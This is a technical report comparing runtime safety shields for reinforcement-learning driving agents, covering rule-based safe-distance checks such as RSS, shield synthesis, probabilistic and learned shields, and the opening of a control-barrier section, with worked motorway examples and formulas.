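# Runtime shields for reinforcement-learning drivers: rule-based, control-barrier and reachability methods compared

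## How a shield sits between a learning driver and the car

A runtime shield is a program that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It checks each action the controller outputs and blocks or corrects unsafe ones before the machine moves. Papers also call it a safety filter, safety layer or safeguard. For cars, the main reason to use a shield is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to drive by trial and error. Such a program will sooner or later try something dangerous, and a single attempt on a motorway can cause a crash. Most driving shields belong to one of three families. Rule-based shields test fixed conditions such as a minimum following distance, control-barrier shields limit how fast a safety margin may shrink, and reachability shields compute where the vehicles could get to. All three occupy the same place in the learning loop.

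### Learning to drive by trial and error

Suppose a program has to learn motorway driving from nothing. At every step it receives a description of the situation, the *state*: its own speed, its position in the lane, the distances and relative speeds of the cars around it. It picks an *action*, such as braking gently or moving left. The traffic moves on, and the program receives a number, the *reward*, which is positive for reaching the right exit and negative for a crash. The program is the *agent*, and the car it drives is the *ego vehicle*. Its rule for choosing actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each possible action. Learning means adjusting the network until the total reward

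$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

is as high as possible on average, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agent is not told which action would have been right, so it has to find out by *exploration*, which means trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. At the start of training, that includes nearly all actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in many driving experiments, estimates from a batch of driving experience which actions turned out better than expected and makes the policy more likely to choose them. It also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, often 20%, so that a single batch does not move the policy far from what worked before.

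### Why penalties leave some crashes in

Heavier crash penalties make such an agent more careful. But the agent maximizes its average score, so under any finite penalty, risky driving can still score higher if crashes are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, and that a pushy style of driving saves time worth 3 points on every journey but crashes once in 1,000 journeys. Crashes then subtract an average of 1 point per journey, so the pushy style comes out ahead. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points makes that style score worse than careful driving, but a style that saves the same time and crashes once in 10,000 journeys still comes out ahead.

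A more principled alternative keeps safety out of the reward and gives the agent a separate cost signal, whose expected value it must hold below a limit. The limit again applies only to an expected value, so a limit of one crash per 10,000 journeys permits crashes at that rate. The agent also has to learn what incurs a cost before it can respect the limit. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that this approach gives no safety guarantee during learning, while rewards derived from a safety rule only minimize the risk of breaking it after training.

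In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff trained a PPO agent without a shield, penalizing it for every collision and every departure from the road. With the most realistic vehicle model they tried, the agent still crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of training. Adding a penalty for following too closely made no significant difference to how training converged.

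Even if crashes in a simulator are acceptable during training, the finished driver may still be unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that trained agents cope badly with situations unlike those they trained on, so even a correctly specified reward does not guarantee a safe policy.

### One cycle with a shield in it

A shield intervenes in the agent's actions without changing its reward. In Wang and Althoff's system, the agent makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds, and one cycle runs as follows.

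1. The agent receives its observation: speed, acceleration, position relative to the lane markings, distance to the goal, and the gaps and relative speeds to the surrounding vehicles.
2. The policy network outputs a *proposed action*, in this case a sequence of steering and acceleration commands for the next two seconds.
3. The shield checks whether the proposed action is safe.
4. The car carries out the *executed action*, which is the proposed action if it passed the check and the shield's correction if it did not.
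5. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the learning algorithm stores the experience for its next update.

Step 5 is complicated because the car may not have taken the action the agent chose, and what the algorithm should learn in that case is a separate subject. Step 3 has to be quick because traffic keeps moving while the shield computes. By the time the car must act, the shield must either have approved the agent's action or have a safe replacement ready.

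The shield stays between the agent and the car after training. The safety guarantee applies to the agent and the shield together, so removing the shield removes the guarantee, even if the agent is well trained.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues describe the check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that returns 1 if it can verify action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The check can reject a harmless action, but it must never accept a dangerous one. A shield is *permissive* if it rarely rejects harmless actions and *conservative* if it often does. How the shield handles rejected actions is a separate design choice, and three approaches are common.

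*Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If the policy gives probability 0.5 to keeping the lane, 0.3 to moving left and 0.2 to braking, and a car is coming up on the left, the mask sets the probability of moving left to zero and rescales the other two to about 0.71 and 0.29. This suits a short list of discrete manoeuvres, because the shield can check them one by one. It suits continuous steering and acceleration much less well, because the shield would have to describe the whole region of safe actions in a form the policy can use. Krasowski and colleagues propose a version for continuous actions that rescales the agent's full range to a smaller box of safe actions, but the smaller box must have the same centre as the full range. If the accelerator and brakes together span −8 to +4 m/s², the centre is −2, so when only braking at 3 m/s² or harder is safe, every box around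 that centre includes unsafe actions. They suggest using more flexible shapes instead.

In *replacement*, the agent chooses an action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. The substitute is either drawn at random from the verified actions or supplied by a fail-safe controller. Replacement works with both discrete and continuous actions. With a fail-safe controller, it is also the least demanding method for the shield, which needs only one safe action and doesn't have to know which others are safe. However, the substitute may have little in common with the action the agent chose.

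*Projection* keeps as close to the agent's wish as it can, by solving

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1 .$$

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the agent selects an acceleration of +1 m/s² and anything above −2 m/s² is unsafe, the car brakes at 2 m/s², whereas a fail-safe replacement might brake with full force. Projection suits continuous steering and acceleration. It often makes no sense for discrete manoeuvres, because there is no clear way to decide whether "move left" is nearer to "brake" or to "keep lane". The optimization problem can also be *infeasible*, meaning that no action satisfies all the constraints, and then the shield needs a backup.

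Among the driving papers in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, seven use replacement, six masking and five projection. Discrete manoeuvres are simpler to shield, and Wang and Althoff found that most published work on shielded driving uses them. But a second planner often has to turn a manoeuvre such as "move left" into steering, and the agent may drive worse than it could with a finer choice of actions.

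### Why "no collision now" is too weak

So far, this report has used "safe" without defining it. The definition needs to cover more than whether an action makes the car hit something in the next moment.

A car travelling at 24 m/s is 30 m from a stationary, broken-down lorry. It has no room to swerve and can brake at 8 m/s² at most, so it needs $24^2/(2\cdot 8)=36$ m to stop and will hit the lorry at almost 10 m/s even if it brakes fully now. But it won't hit the lorry in the next tenth of a second, whatever the driver does, so a shield that checked only that far ahead would accept this state. It would keep allowing the driver to hold its speed until the lorry was 2.4 m away.

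What the shield must protect, then, is a set of states from which there is always a way to carry on safely. With $d$ for the distance to the lorry and $v$ for the speed, that set is

$$\mathcal S=\left\{(d,v)\ :\ \frac{v^2}{2\cdot 8}\le d\right\}.$$

While the car brakes fully, its distance to the lorry and its stopping distance both shrink at rate $v$. The difference between them stays constant, so a car inside $\mathcal S$ can stay inside until it stands still. A set is *controlled invariant* if, from every state in it, some choice of actions can always keep the car in it. The set of all states with $d>0$, meaning no collision now, is not controlled invariant. A shield's *safe set* is the set of states the shield is built to keep the car in, and the guarantee depends on that set being controlled invariant. The guarantee then follows by induction, because the car starts in the set, the set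 contains no collisions, and from every state in it the shield can find an action that leads to another state in it.

The same reasoning works when the surroundings can move, unlike a parked lorry. For a model with finitely many states, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that works backwards from collisions. It first marks all collision states as dangerous. It then marks every state from which the surroundings can force the car into a dangerous state, whatever action the agent picks, and repeats this step until it finds no new states. The unmarked states form the safe set. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but a realistic traffic scene has continuous positions and speeds, so its states can't be listed one by one. Much of the difference between the families of shield lies in how they find or approximate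 the safe set without such a list.

The induction also requires the car to start in a state the shield can verify as safe, which is not always the case in real traffic. When Wang and Althoff placed their ego vehicle in recorded motorway scenes, 16.48% of the scenes began in a state from which their shield could find no safe course along the road. Some of the recorded drivers were probably following too closely, but the shield also uses a simplified safe set that is smaller than the true one, so the figure does not measure how often people drove recklessly.

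### Legal safety

On a real road, no shield can guarantee that the ego vehicle will avoid a collision whatever other drivers do. The driver in the next lane can steer into it, and there may be no action that prevents this. If the shield had to allow for that possibility, it would find no safe action on any busy motorway, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that where no safe action exists, there is formally no shield to compute. A practical shield therefore has to guarantee a weaker form of safety.

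In driving, people usually want a shield to guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the ego vehicle causes no collision as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. If another road user breaks the rules and causes a collision, it does not count as a failure of the shield. Wang and Althoff also ran their shielded car with randomly chosen actions, and 11.51% of the runs ended in collisions caused by other vehicles, none of which count as shield failures. Driving papers commonly use "provably safe" in this sense, though a passenger might understand it differently.

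### From traffic lights to learning agents

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs too complex to verify completely. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may respond to sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, but only a few properties are critical: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are briefly red before green passes from one to the other. The shield is a small additional circuit that watches the controller's outputs and enforces these properties, regardless of how the controller works internally. It must prevent every violation (correctness) and otherwise leave the outputs unchanged (minimum interference).

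In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, presented at AAAI 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues put such a circuit into the learning loop. (The later overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* credits the idea first to a 2017 journal article on shield synthesis from the same circle of researchers.) Their shield can sit before the agent and mask unsafe actions, or after it and replace them. They compute the shield in advance from a safety rule in formal logic and a coarse model of the environment, treating driving as a game against the environment. Their example is a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, when nothing has yet gone wrong.

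The move to reinforcement learning made the shield's job harder. Bloem and colleagues could assume that the shield would only have to correct a controller's rare mistakes, but an agent at the start of training is nearly always wrong, so the shield may have to correct it all the time.

### Recordings, simulators and one scene

Experiments with driving shields use the same few sources of traffic data. The highD dataset contains 16.5 hours of drone recordings from six places on German motorways, in which the vehicles cover more than 45,000 km. CommonRoad is an open format and benchmark collection for motion planning, in which a scenario combines a road, its traffic and a task for the ego vehicle. Wang and Althoff turned highD into 2,816 CommonRoad scenarios of 40 seconds each. In each scenario, they removed a randomly chosen vehicle and gave the ego vehicle the task of getting from the removed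 vehicle's starting state to its final state.

The other cars in such a scenario replay their recorded paths, so they behave as real drivers did but do not react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes where the deleted car kept going, the car behind may hit it. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, avoids this by computing each car's next move from a model of driver behaviour, so a following car slows down when the ego vehicle does. The reactions are only as realistic as the model, and an agent might learn to rely on following cars that always give way. Collision rates from the two kinds of test are therefore hard to compare.

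A single scene with fixed numbers makes the shields easier to compare. The ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a straight motorway. A leading vehicle drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in the same lane, with a bumper-to-bumper gap of 50 m. Both can brake at 8 m/s². The reaction time is zero, so the ego vehicle starts to brake as soon as the shield commands it. How the leading vehicle might behave and how the shield measures danger determine whether this state belongs to the safe set and what the ego vehicle may still do in it.

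## Rule-based shields for safe distances and traffic rules

A rule-based shield needs a test that separates safe states from dangerous ones. Engineers can derive the test by hand as an inequality, or they can write the rule in formal logic and use an algorithm to compute which states are safe. For one car following another, the inequality can be derived in a few lines of school physics.

### The safe following distance

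The main danger in following a car is that it may suddenly brake as hard as it can. From speed $v_f$ and with deceleration $b_f$, it stops after $v_f^2/(2b_f)$. The ego vehicle behind it, with speed $v_r$ and deceleration $b_r$, needs $v_r^2/(2b_r)$, and the gap has to cover the difference. In the motorway scene that difference is

$$\frac{30^2}{2\cdot 8}-\frac{20^2}{2\cdot 8}=56.25-25=31.25\ \text{m}.$$

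The actual gap is 50 m, so the state is safe with 18.75 m to spare. If both cars hold their speed, the gap shrinks by 10 m every second and the ego vehicle has to start braking within 1.9 seconds. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds raises the safe distance from 31.25 m to 40.25 m, because the car covers 9 m before its brakes act.

This calculation is the core of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it because test mileage cannot settle whether a car is safe enough. To show by driving alone that a car causes fewer than one death in a billion hours, a company would need about 30 billion miles, and it would have to start again after every change to the software. Their formula allows for the worst thing the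 ego vehicle might do before it reacts, which is to accelerate:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

Here $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the maximum acceleration during that time, and $[x]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. With $\rho=0.3$ s and $a=4$ m/s², the safe distance in the scene rises to 45.02 m.

The response time also has to include the interval between two decisions of the shield, because the shield can't correct an action it has already let through. Suppose it decides every 0.4 seconds, as in Wang and Althoff's system, the brakes act at once, and the agent asks for full acceleration of 4 m/s². The formula then gives 49.73 m, so the shield would let the car accelerate, with 27 cm left over.

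The formula can give too short a distance when the ego vehicle can brake harder than the leading vehicle. Its proof assumes that the ego vehicle brakes no harder than the leading vehicle might, as in the scene, where their brakes are equal. The gap is then smallest when both have stopped. If the leading vehicle is instead a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², the formula gives 6.25 m. But if both brake fully, the ego vehicle gains 12.5 m on the lorry before their speeds match, so it hits the lorry while both are still moving. A shield for a vehicle that can brake harder than the traffic around it must also check the gap at the moment when the speeds are equal.

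### What RSS requires of each driver

RSS also prescribes how the rear car must respond when the safe distance is lost. From the moment the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate by at most $a$ during its response time. It must then brake by at least $b_r$ until the gap is safe again. If it comes to a standstill, it must stay stopped while the gap is too small. The front car must not brake harder than $b_f$.

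The induction from the previous section proves that this prevents rear-end collisions. When the gap stops being safe, a car that responds correctly either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) modeled the longitudinal rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, and obtained a machine-checked proof that the rule is collision-free and optimal.

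Sideways movement gets a similar rule. Each car might steer towards the other during the response time, with lateral acceleration $a'$, and then needs some room to cancel its sideways speed with lateral deceleration $b'$. For a car that moves towards its neighbour at speed $u$, the room it uses up is

$$D(u)=u\rho+\tfrac12 a'\rho^2+\frac{(u+a'\rho)^2}{2b'},$$

and the safe lateral distance between two cars is $D(u_1)+D(u_2)+\mu$. The margin $\mu$ is there because no car holds its line perfectly. Take a response time of 0.3 s and 1 m/s² for both lateral limits (numbers chosen only for illustration). A car that drifts at 1 m/s towards a neighbour that keeps straight then needs 1.28 m plus $\mu$.

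RSS counts a situation as dangerous only when the following distance and the lateral distance are both too small, because cars side by side never have a safe following distance and cars in the same lane never have a safe lateral one. The distance that became unsafe last determines how each car must respond. If a car cuts in from the next lane, the lateral distance became unsafe last, so that car has to stop moving sideways. If a car closes in from behind, it has to brake. When another driver ignores these duties, the ego vehicle must also take evasive action if it can do so without breaking the rules towards anyone else.

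The ego vehicle checks each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit. This works only because the rules never require opposite actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of an additional rule that a car should speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. That rule could require acceleration while the car in front requires braking, and the shield would then have to assess all the vehicles together.

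When the ego vehicle follows another car, RSS guarantees that it will not hit that car, as long as the car ahead neither reverses nor brakes harder than $b_f$. The ego vehicle cannot observe how hard another car can brake, so someone has to choose $b_f$. If it is infinite, the shield must treat every car ahead as if it were parked, and the safe distance in the scene becomes 56.25 m, more than the gap of 50 m. The safe distance also depends on the ego vehicle's own braking, and is exactly 50 m if the shield can count on only 6 m/s² from it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because setting them means deciding what one driver may expect of another. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists assumptions about other road users that developers of such safety models have to consider.

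### Masking a lane change

Before a lane change, the shield must check the distance to both the new car ahead and the new car behind. Suppose the motorway scene has a left lane, where a car travelling at 28 m/s is 15 m ahead of the ego vehicle and another travelling at 38 m/s is 40 m behind it. The ego vehicle needs 7.25 m to the car ahead, so that gap is large enough. The car behind needs 34 m if its driver reacts instantly, but 72 m if the driver takes a second to react. Under the second, more realistic assumption, the 40 m gap is too short, so the shield removes "move left" from the agent's list of actions and leaves "keep lane" and "brake".

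Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, combined formal safety checks of lane changes with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward, or *Q-value*, of each manoeuvre. A mask removes the unsafe manoeuvres, and the agent picks the remaining one with the highest Q-value. An earlier lane-change agent did this under the name Q-masking, according to *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Mirchevska and colleagues' agent received only 13 numbers about its surroundings and had to stay near a desired speed on simulated motorways. It learned this without causing a collision and drove better than the elaborate hand-written driver they compared it with. Wang and Althoff classify its safety guarantee as infinite-time, based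 on physical limits and traffic rules.

A shield that allows lane changes on these terms relies on the car behind to brake if necessary, so its guarantee depends on how quickly the driver behind reacts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the alternative of changing lanes only when nobody else has to adjust, because a car that drove like that would hold up traffic.

Simpler tests that look similar guarantee much less. Wang and Althoff's survey lists several shields as having no formal guarantee because they require a constant gap, require a constant number of seconds behind the car ahead, or assume that the other car keeps its speed. In this scene, if the leading vehicle were certain to stay at 20 m/s, the gap would shrink by only 6.25 m while the ego vehicle braked to the same speed. A shield with that assumption would accept a gap of 10 m, and the ego vehicle would crash if the leading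 vehicle braked hard. A 1.5-second rule requires 45 m at 30 m/s, which is plenty behind a car at 20 m/s, but the ego vehicle needs almost 55 m behind a car at 5 m/s.

### Junctions, where braking can be the dangerous choice

Under every car-following rule, the shield can always fall back on braking, because braking never brings the ego vehicle closer to the car ahead than driving on would.

Braking can be the worst choice at a junction. Suppose a 4.5 m long ego vehicle approaches a 3.5 m wide crossing lane at 10 m/s, with its front bumper 3 m from the lane's edge. A car on the crossing road is 20 m away and travels at 15 m/s. If the ego vehicle continues at the same speed, it clears the lane after 1.1 seconds, and the other car arrives after 1.3 seconds. If the shield brakes fully at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle stops after 6.25 m, blocking the crossing lane. The other driver, who takes a second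 to react before braking, hits it at about 12 m/s. Wang and Althoff list an RSS-based shield for intersections as having no guarantee because it assumes that braking is always safe there.

RSS has separate definitions for junctions. It treats each road through the junction as a *route*, and one route may have priority over another. Two cars are at a safe distance if, for example, the one without priority can still stop before it enters the other's route, or if they cannot reach any shared point at the same time. If the car without priority could still stop when the danger arose, only that car has to brake. Even a car with priority, such as one with a green light, must brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has enough distance to do so.

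A shield can also be too cautious. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning with Formal Methods*, warns that if the definition of safety is not tight enough, a program may be able to verify only trivial actions, such as standing still at an urban intersection, which would never cause a crash but would also never get the car across.

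### From a traffic rule to a game

Every new kind of situation needs another derivation like these. Shield synthesis, which Alshiekh and colleagues applied to learning agents, uses an algorithm to do that work.

The rule is usually a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The formula $\Box\,\neg\text{crash}$ means that at every moment from now on there is no crash. A rule may also refer to the past, for instance by forbidding a lane change unless the indicator was on for the previous two steps. For this rule, the algorithm translates the formula into a small automaton that counts how long the indicator has been on, and adds this count to the state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that every safety rule of this kind reduces to never entering a bad state of the enlarged model.

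In the resulting game between the agent and the traffic, the safe set is called the *winning region*.

A small example shows how the backward search from the previous section finds dangerous states. The gap to the car ahead is a whole number of cells, and the closing speed is between −1 (the gap grows) and 2 cells per step. In each step, the agent first lowers the closing speed by 1, keeps it, or raises it by 1. Then the car ahead drives on steadily or drops back by one cell. The gap shrinks by the new closing speed, plus one cell if the car ahead dropped back. A gap of zero or less is a crash. The table shows the pass in which the search marks each state as dangerous.

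| Closing speed | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | pass 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 2 | safe | safe |

The first pass marks the three states from which the traffic can force a crash in one step, even if the agent brakes. When the gap is 3 and the closing speed is 2, braking avoids an immediate crash. But if the car ahead drops back, the agent is left with a gap of 1 and a closing speed of 1. That state is already marked, so the second pass marks the starting state too. The third pass finds no new states, so the search ends.

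The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. With a gap of 4 and a closing speed of 1, the agent may brake or hold its speed, but it may not accelerate, because that could lead to a gap of 1 and a closing speed of 2. Within the game, this is the best possible result, because the car never crashes and the shield blocks an action only if the traffic could then force a crash.

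A state that is safe in the game can lead to a collision on the road, because a braking car in the game has its lower speed for the entire step, whereas a real car slows down gradually. While its closing speed falls from 2 to 1, a real car covers 1.5 cells instead of 1. Suppose the gap is 4 and the closing speed is 2, which the table lists as safe. If the agent brakes and the car ahead drops back twice in a row, the gap in the game goes from 4 to 2 to 1. On the road it goes from 4 to 1.5 to 0, and the cars touch.

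The algorithm is correct, but the model leaves out something that real cars do, and the proof covers only the model. One repair is to count each step at the higher of its two speeds, which makes the smallest safe gap 2 cells at closing speed 0, 4 at closing speed 1 and 7 at closing speed 2. The shield is then right about braking, but it also rejects some states that a real car could handle.

The choice of what to include in a state matters in the same way. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) describe a car between two walls. At many positions, the car is safe if it arrives slowly but certain to crash if it arrives fast. A model that records only positions treats both cases as the same state. Their algorithm computes speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from recent positions, so the designer can set limits on them. They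 prove that a limit on the $k$-th derivative requires, in general, a memory of exactly $k$ past states, one fewer than the standard construction uses. With 100 possible positions, a limit on jerk therefore needs a million histories instead of 100 million.

### Checking only the next few moments

*Online model checking* avoids computing the entire winning region by examining only what could follow from the current situation. Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, used this method to build a shield for a motorway case study set as a challenge by the ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods. In each cycle, the agent ranks its manoeuvres from best to worst. The shield copies the current positions and speeds into a formal model and searches for a course of events in which the top manoeuvre breaks the safety rule. If it finds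 one, it checks the next manoeuvre, and it executes the first for which it finds no violation.

The rule requires a *time to collision* (the gap divided by the closing speed) of at least 2 seconds with every other vehicle. Tran and colleagues took this threshold from Japanese and United Nations safety guidelines. They tested several agents on one-lane and three-lane roads in highway-env, a motorway simulator, and report that the shield effectively prevented collisions while slightly reducing driving efficiency.

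However, the rule is weaker than the RSS distance. In the motorway scene, the time to collision falls from 5 seconds to 2 seconds when the gap reaches 20 m. By then the ego vehicle is already 11.25 m too close to stop behind a leader that brakes fully. If the leader brakes fully at that point, the ego vehicle can only match its deceleration, so the closing speed stays at 10 m/s and the cars collide two seconds later. The time to collision is also infinite for two cars at equal speed, even if they are a metre apart.

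The set of states that satisfy the rule is not controlled invariant, because traffic can leave the agent with no manoeuvre that obeys the rule. A longer search would find some of these situations in advance, but Tran and colleagues limit the search to the time until the next check to ensure that it finishes. Their shield therefore guarantees at most that the rule holds until that check, for the movements that the model includes.

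### Shields that accept some risk

Treating traffic as an opponent can leave the agent with no safe action. A *probabilistic shield* instead uses the likelihood of each event, which it takes from a Markov decision process, a model that assigns a probability to every outcome of every action. For each action, the shield computes the probability of reaching a bad state within a fixed number of steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The number of steps has to be finite because even a tiny risk per step would almost certainly lead to a crash given unlimited time.

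Suppose that in the small game the car ahead drops back with probability 0.1 in each step. With a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 2, an agent that brakes crashes only if the car ahead drops back twice in a row, which has probability 0.01. With a gap of 5 and the same closing speed, holding speed for one more step carries a crash risk of 0.028. The shield from the previous game would forbid this, but a probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.05 would allow it.

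However, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk. Each check assumes safe behaviour from then on, so the shield may permit the same risk again at the next step. An agent that takes a hundred independent risks, each with a 1% chance of a crash, has a 63% chance of crashing at least once.

No shield can keep the total risk within a set limit and also never interfere with an agent that is already safe enough. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The agent enters one of two situations, each with probability 0.5, and in either it can choose a harmless action or a reckless one that is certain to end badly. The limit on the total risk is 0.5. An agent that is reckless in only one of the situations, whichever it is, stays within the limit.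 To leave all such agents alone, the shield must permit the reckless action in both situations, but then an agent that is reckless in both always ends badly. The shield can't prevent this because in any one run it observes only one situation and can't know what the agent would have done in the other.

Heck and colleagues therefore offer compromises. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about situations it has not observed. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no risk. An *optimistic* shield assumes the best and tracks the risk already taken. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. They also build shields step by step from records of past behaviour. These shields keep the total risk below the limit and become more permissive as the records grow, but they may need a great many records.

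### A learned shield in a simulated city

The shields above all need a model of how traffic moves. *Probabilistic logic shields* don't, because they look only at the next step. A short program of logical rules computes the probability that an action is safe, $P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)$. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this number and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the policy from the previous section gives 0.5 to keeping the lane, 0.3 to moving left and 0.2 to braking. If moving left is safe with a probability of only 0.1 and the other actions are certainly safe, the new probabilities are about 0.68, 0.04 and 0.27. Moving left becomes rare but remains possible, whereas a mask would have removed it.

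Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend this to longer manoeuvres, which they call *options*. Each option is a drive to the next intersection in one of four directions. An option is safe only if every step in it is, so an option of ten steps, each safe with a probability of 0.99, is safe with a probability of about 0.90. Calculating this in advance would require the car's position at each step. Ascari and colleagues instead train a *safety critic*, a neural network that learns from experience how likely each option is to end without a violation, and use its estimates to reweight the options.

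They tested the method in LogiCity, a simulator in which an agent moves through a city grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, and an episode ends if it breaks a safety rule. Half of the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The larger map has 43 × 43 cells and includes a military zone that the agent must never enter. The smaller map has 23 × 23 cells and simulates inertia: with a probability of 0.3, the agent has to repeat its previous move, so it can't rely on stopping at the last moment. They used PPO throughout and averaged the results over ten training runs with different random seeds.

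| Compared with | Map | Fewer violations, critic trained beforehand | Fewer violations, critic trained alongside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with options, no shield | large | near-zero violations | 87% |
| PPO with options and a cost limit | large | near-zero violations | 83% |
| PPO with options and a cost limit | small | 99% | 80% |
| PPO with options and penalties | small | 99% | 79% |
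| PPO with a one-step logic shield | small | 98% | 75% |

On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield also committed few violations, but it never learned to reach the goal, so that comparison is weak evidence about safety. The small map is a better test because every agent learned to drive almost optimally there. The one-step shield still allowed far more violations than the option shield, so looking ahead evidently helps when the car can't stop at once. However, the best results require a critic already trained on movement data, which must first be collected on the same map.

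Unlike the winning region of a game, the critic's estimates are not guaranteed to be correct. Ascari and colleagues prove that the quantity being estimated is well defined, but a network's estimate of it can be wrong, particularly in states the agent has seldom visited. They also assume correct rules and noise-free sensors. One of those rules treats stopping as safe in every state. That works in LogiCity, where an agent breaks a rule only by moving into an occupied or forbidden cell, but at the junction described earlier it would leave the car standing in front of crossing traffic.

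## Control barrier shields

A rule-based check either accepts or rejects an action. For an agent that outputs continuous steering and acceleration, the shield must also determine how much of a rejected action it can keep. Control barrier shields do this with a safety margin $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. They limit how fast $h$ may shrink, and the limit tightens as $h$ gets smaller.

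### The barrier condition

The standard method needs a model in which the action enters linearly:

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u .$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action, and the dot means rate of change. The term $f(x)$ describes how the state changes when the action is zero, and $g(x)$ describes how strongly the action affects that change. Both can be complicated functions of the state. A car whose action is braking or accelerating fits this form, because doubling the action doubles the rate at which its speed changes.

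The safe set consists of all states with $h(x)\ge 0$, where $h$ is a smooth function. The shield permits only actions for which

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\gamma h,\qquad \gamma>0 .$$

If the margin $h$ shrinks as fast as the condition allows, it follows the curve $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which approaches zero without reaching it. Otherwise, the margin stays on or above that curve, because the condition keeps the derivative of $e^{\gamma t}h$, which is $e^{\gamma t}(\dot h+\gamma h)$, at zero or above, so $e^{\gamma t}h(t)$ never drops below $h(0)$. If the car starts outside the safe set, $h$ is negative and the condition requires the margin to grow.

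The proof requires a suitable action to exist, so $h$ is a control barrier function only if, in every safe state, some action within the car's physical limits satisfies the condition.

By the chain rule,

$$\dot h=\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}f(x)+\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}g(x)\,u ,$$

and in any given state everything on the right except $u$ is a known number. The condition is therefore a linear inequality in the action. If the action is an acceleration alone, the inequality is an upper or lower bound. If it combines acceleration and steering, the inequality cuts the plane of possible actions along a straight line. Several margins give several lines, and the permitted actions form a region with straight edges. The shield then solves

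$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\lVert u-u_{\text{RL}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Au\le b ,$$

where $u_{\text{RL}}$ is the agent's proposed action and each row of $A$ and $b$ holds one inequality. This is projection in the form of a *quadratic program*, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly.

### What γ does in the motorway scene

In the motorway scene, a natural margin is the gap minus the safe following distance:

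$$h=d-\frac{v_r^2}{16}+\frac{v_f^2}{16}=50-31.25=18.75\ \text{m}.$$

With $a$ for the ego vehicle's acceleration and $a_f$ for the leading vehicle's, the margin changes at the rate

$$\dot h=v_f-v_r+\frac{v_f a_f}{8}-\frac{v_r a}{8}.$$

The shield can't choose $a_f$, so it assumes the worst, full braking at $a_f=-8$ m/s². The rate becomes $-30-3.75a$, and the condition $-30-3.75a\ge-18.75\gamma$ simplifies to

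$$a\le 5\gamma-8\ \text{m/s}^2 .$$

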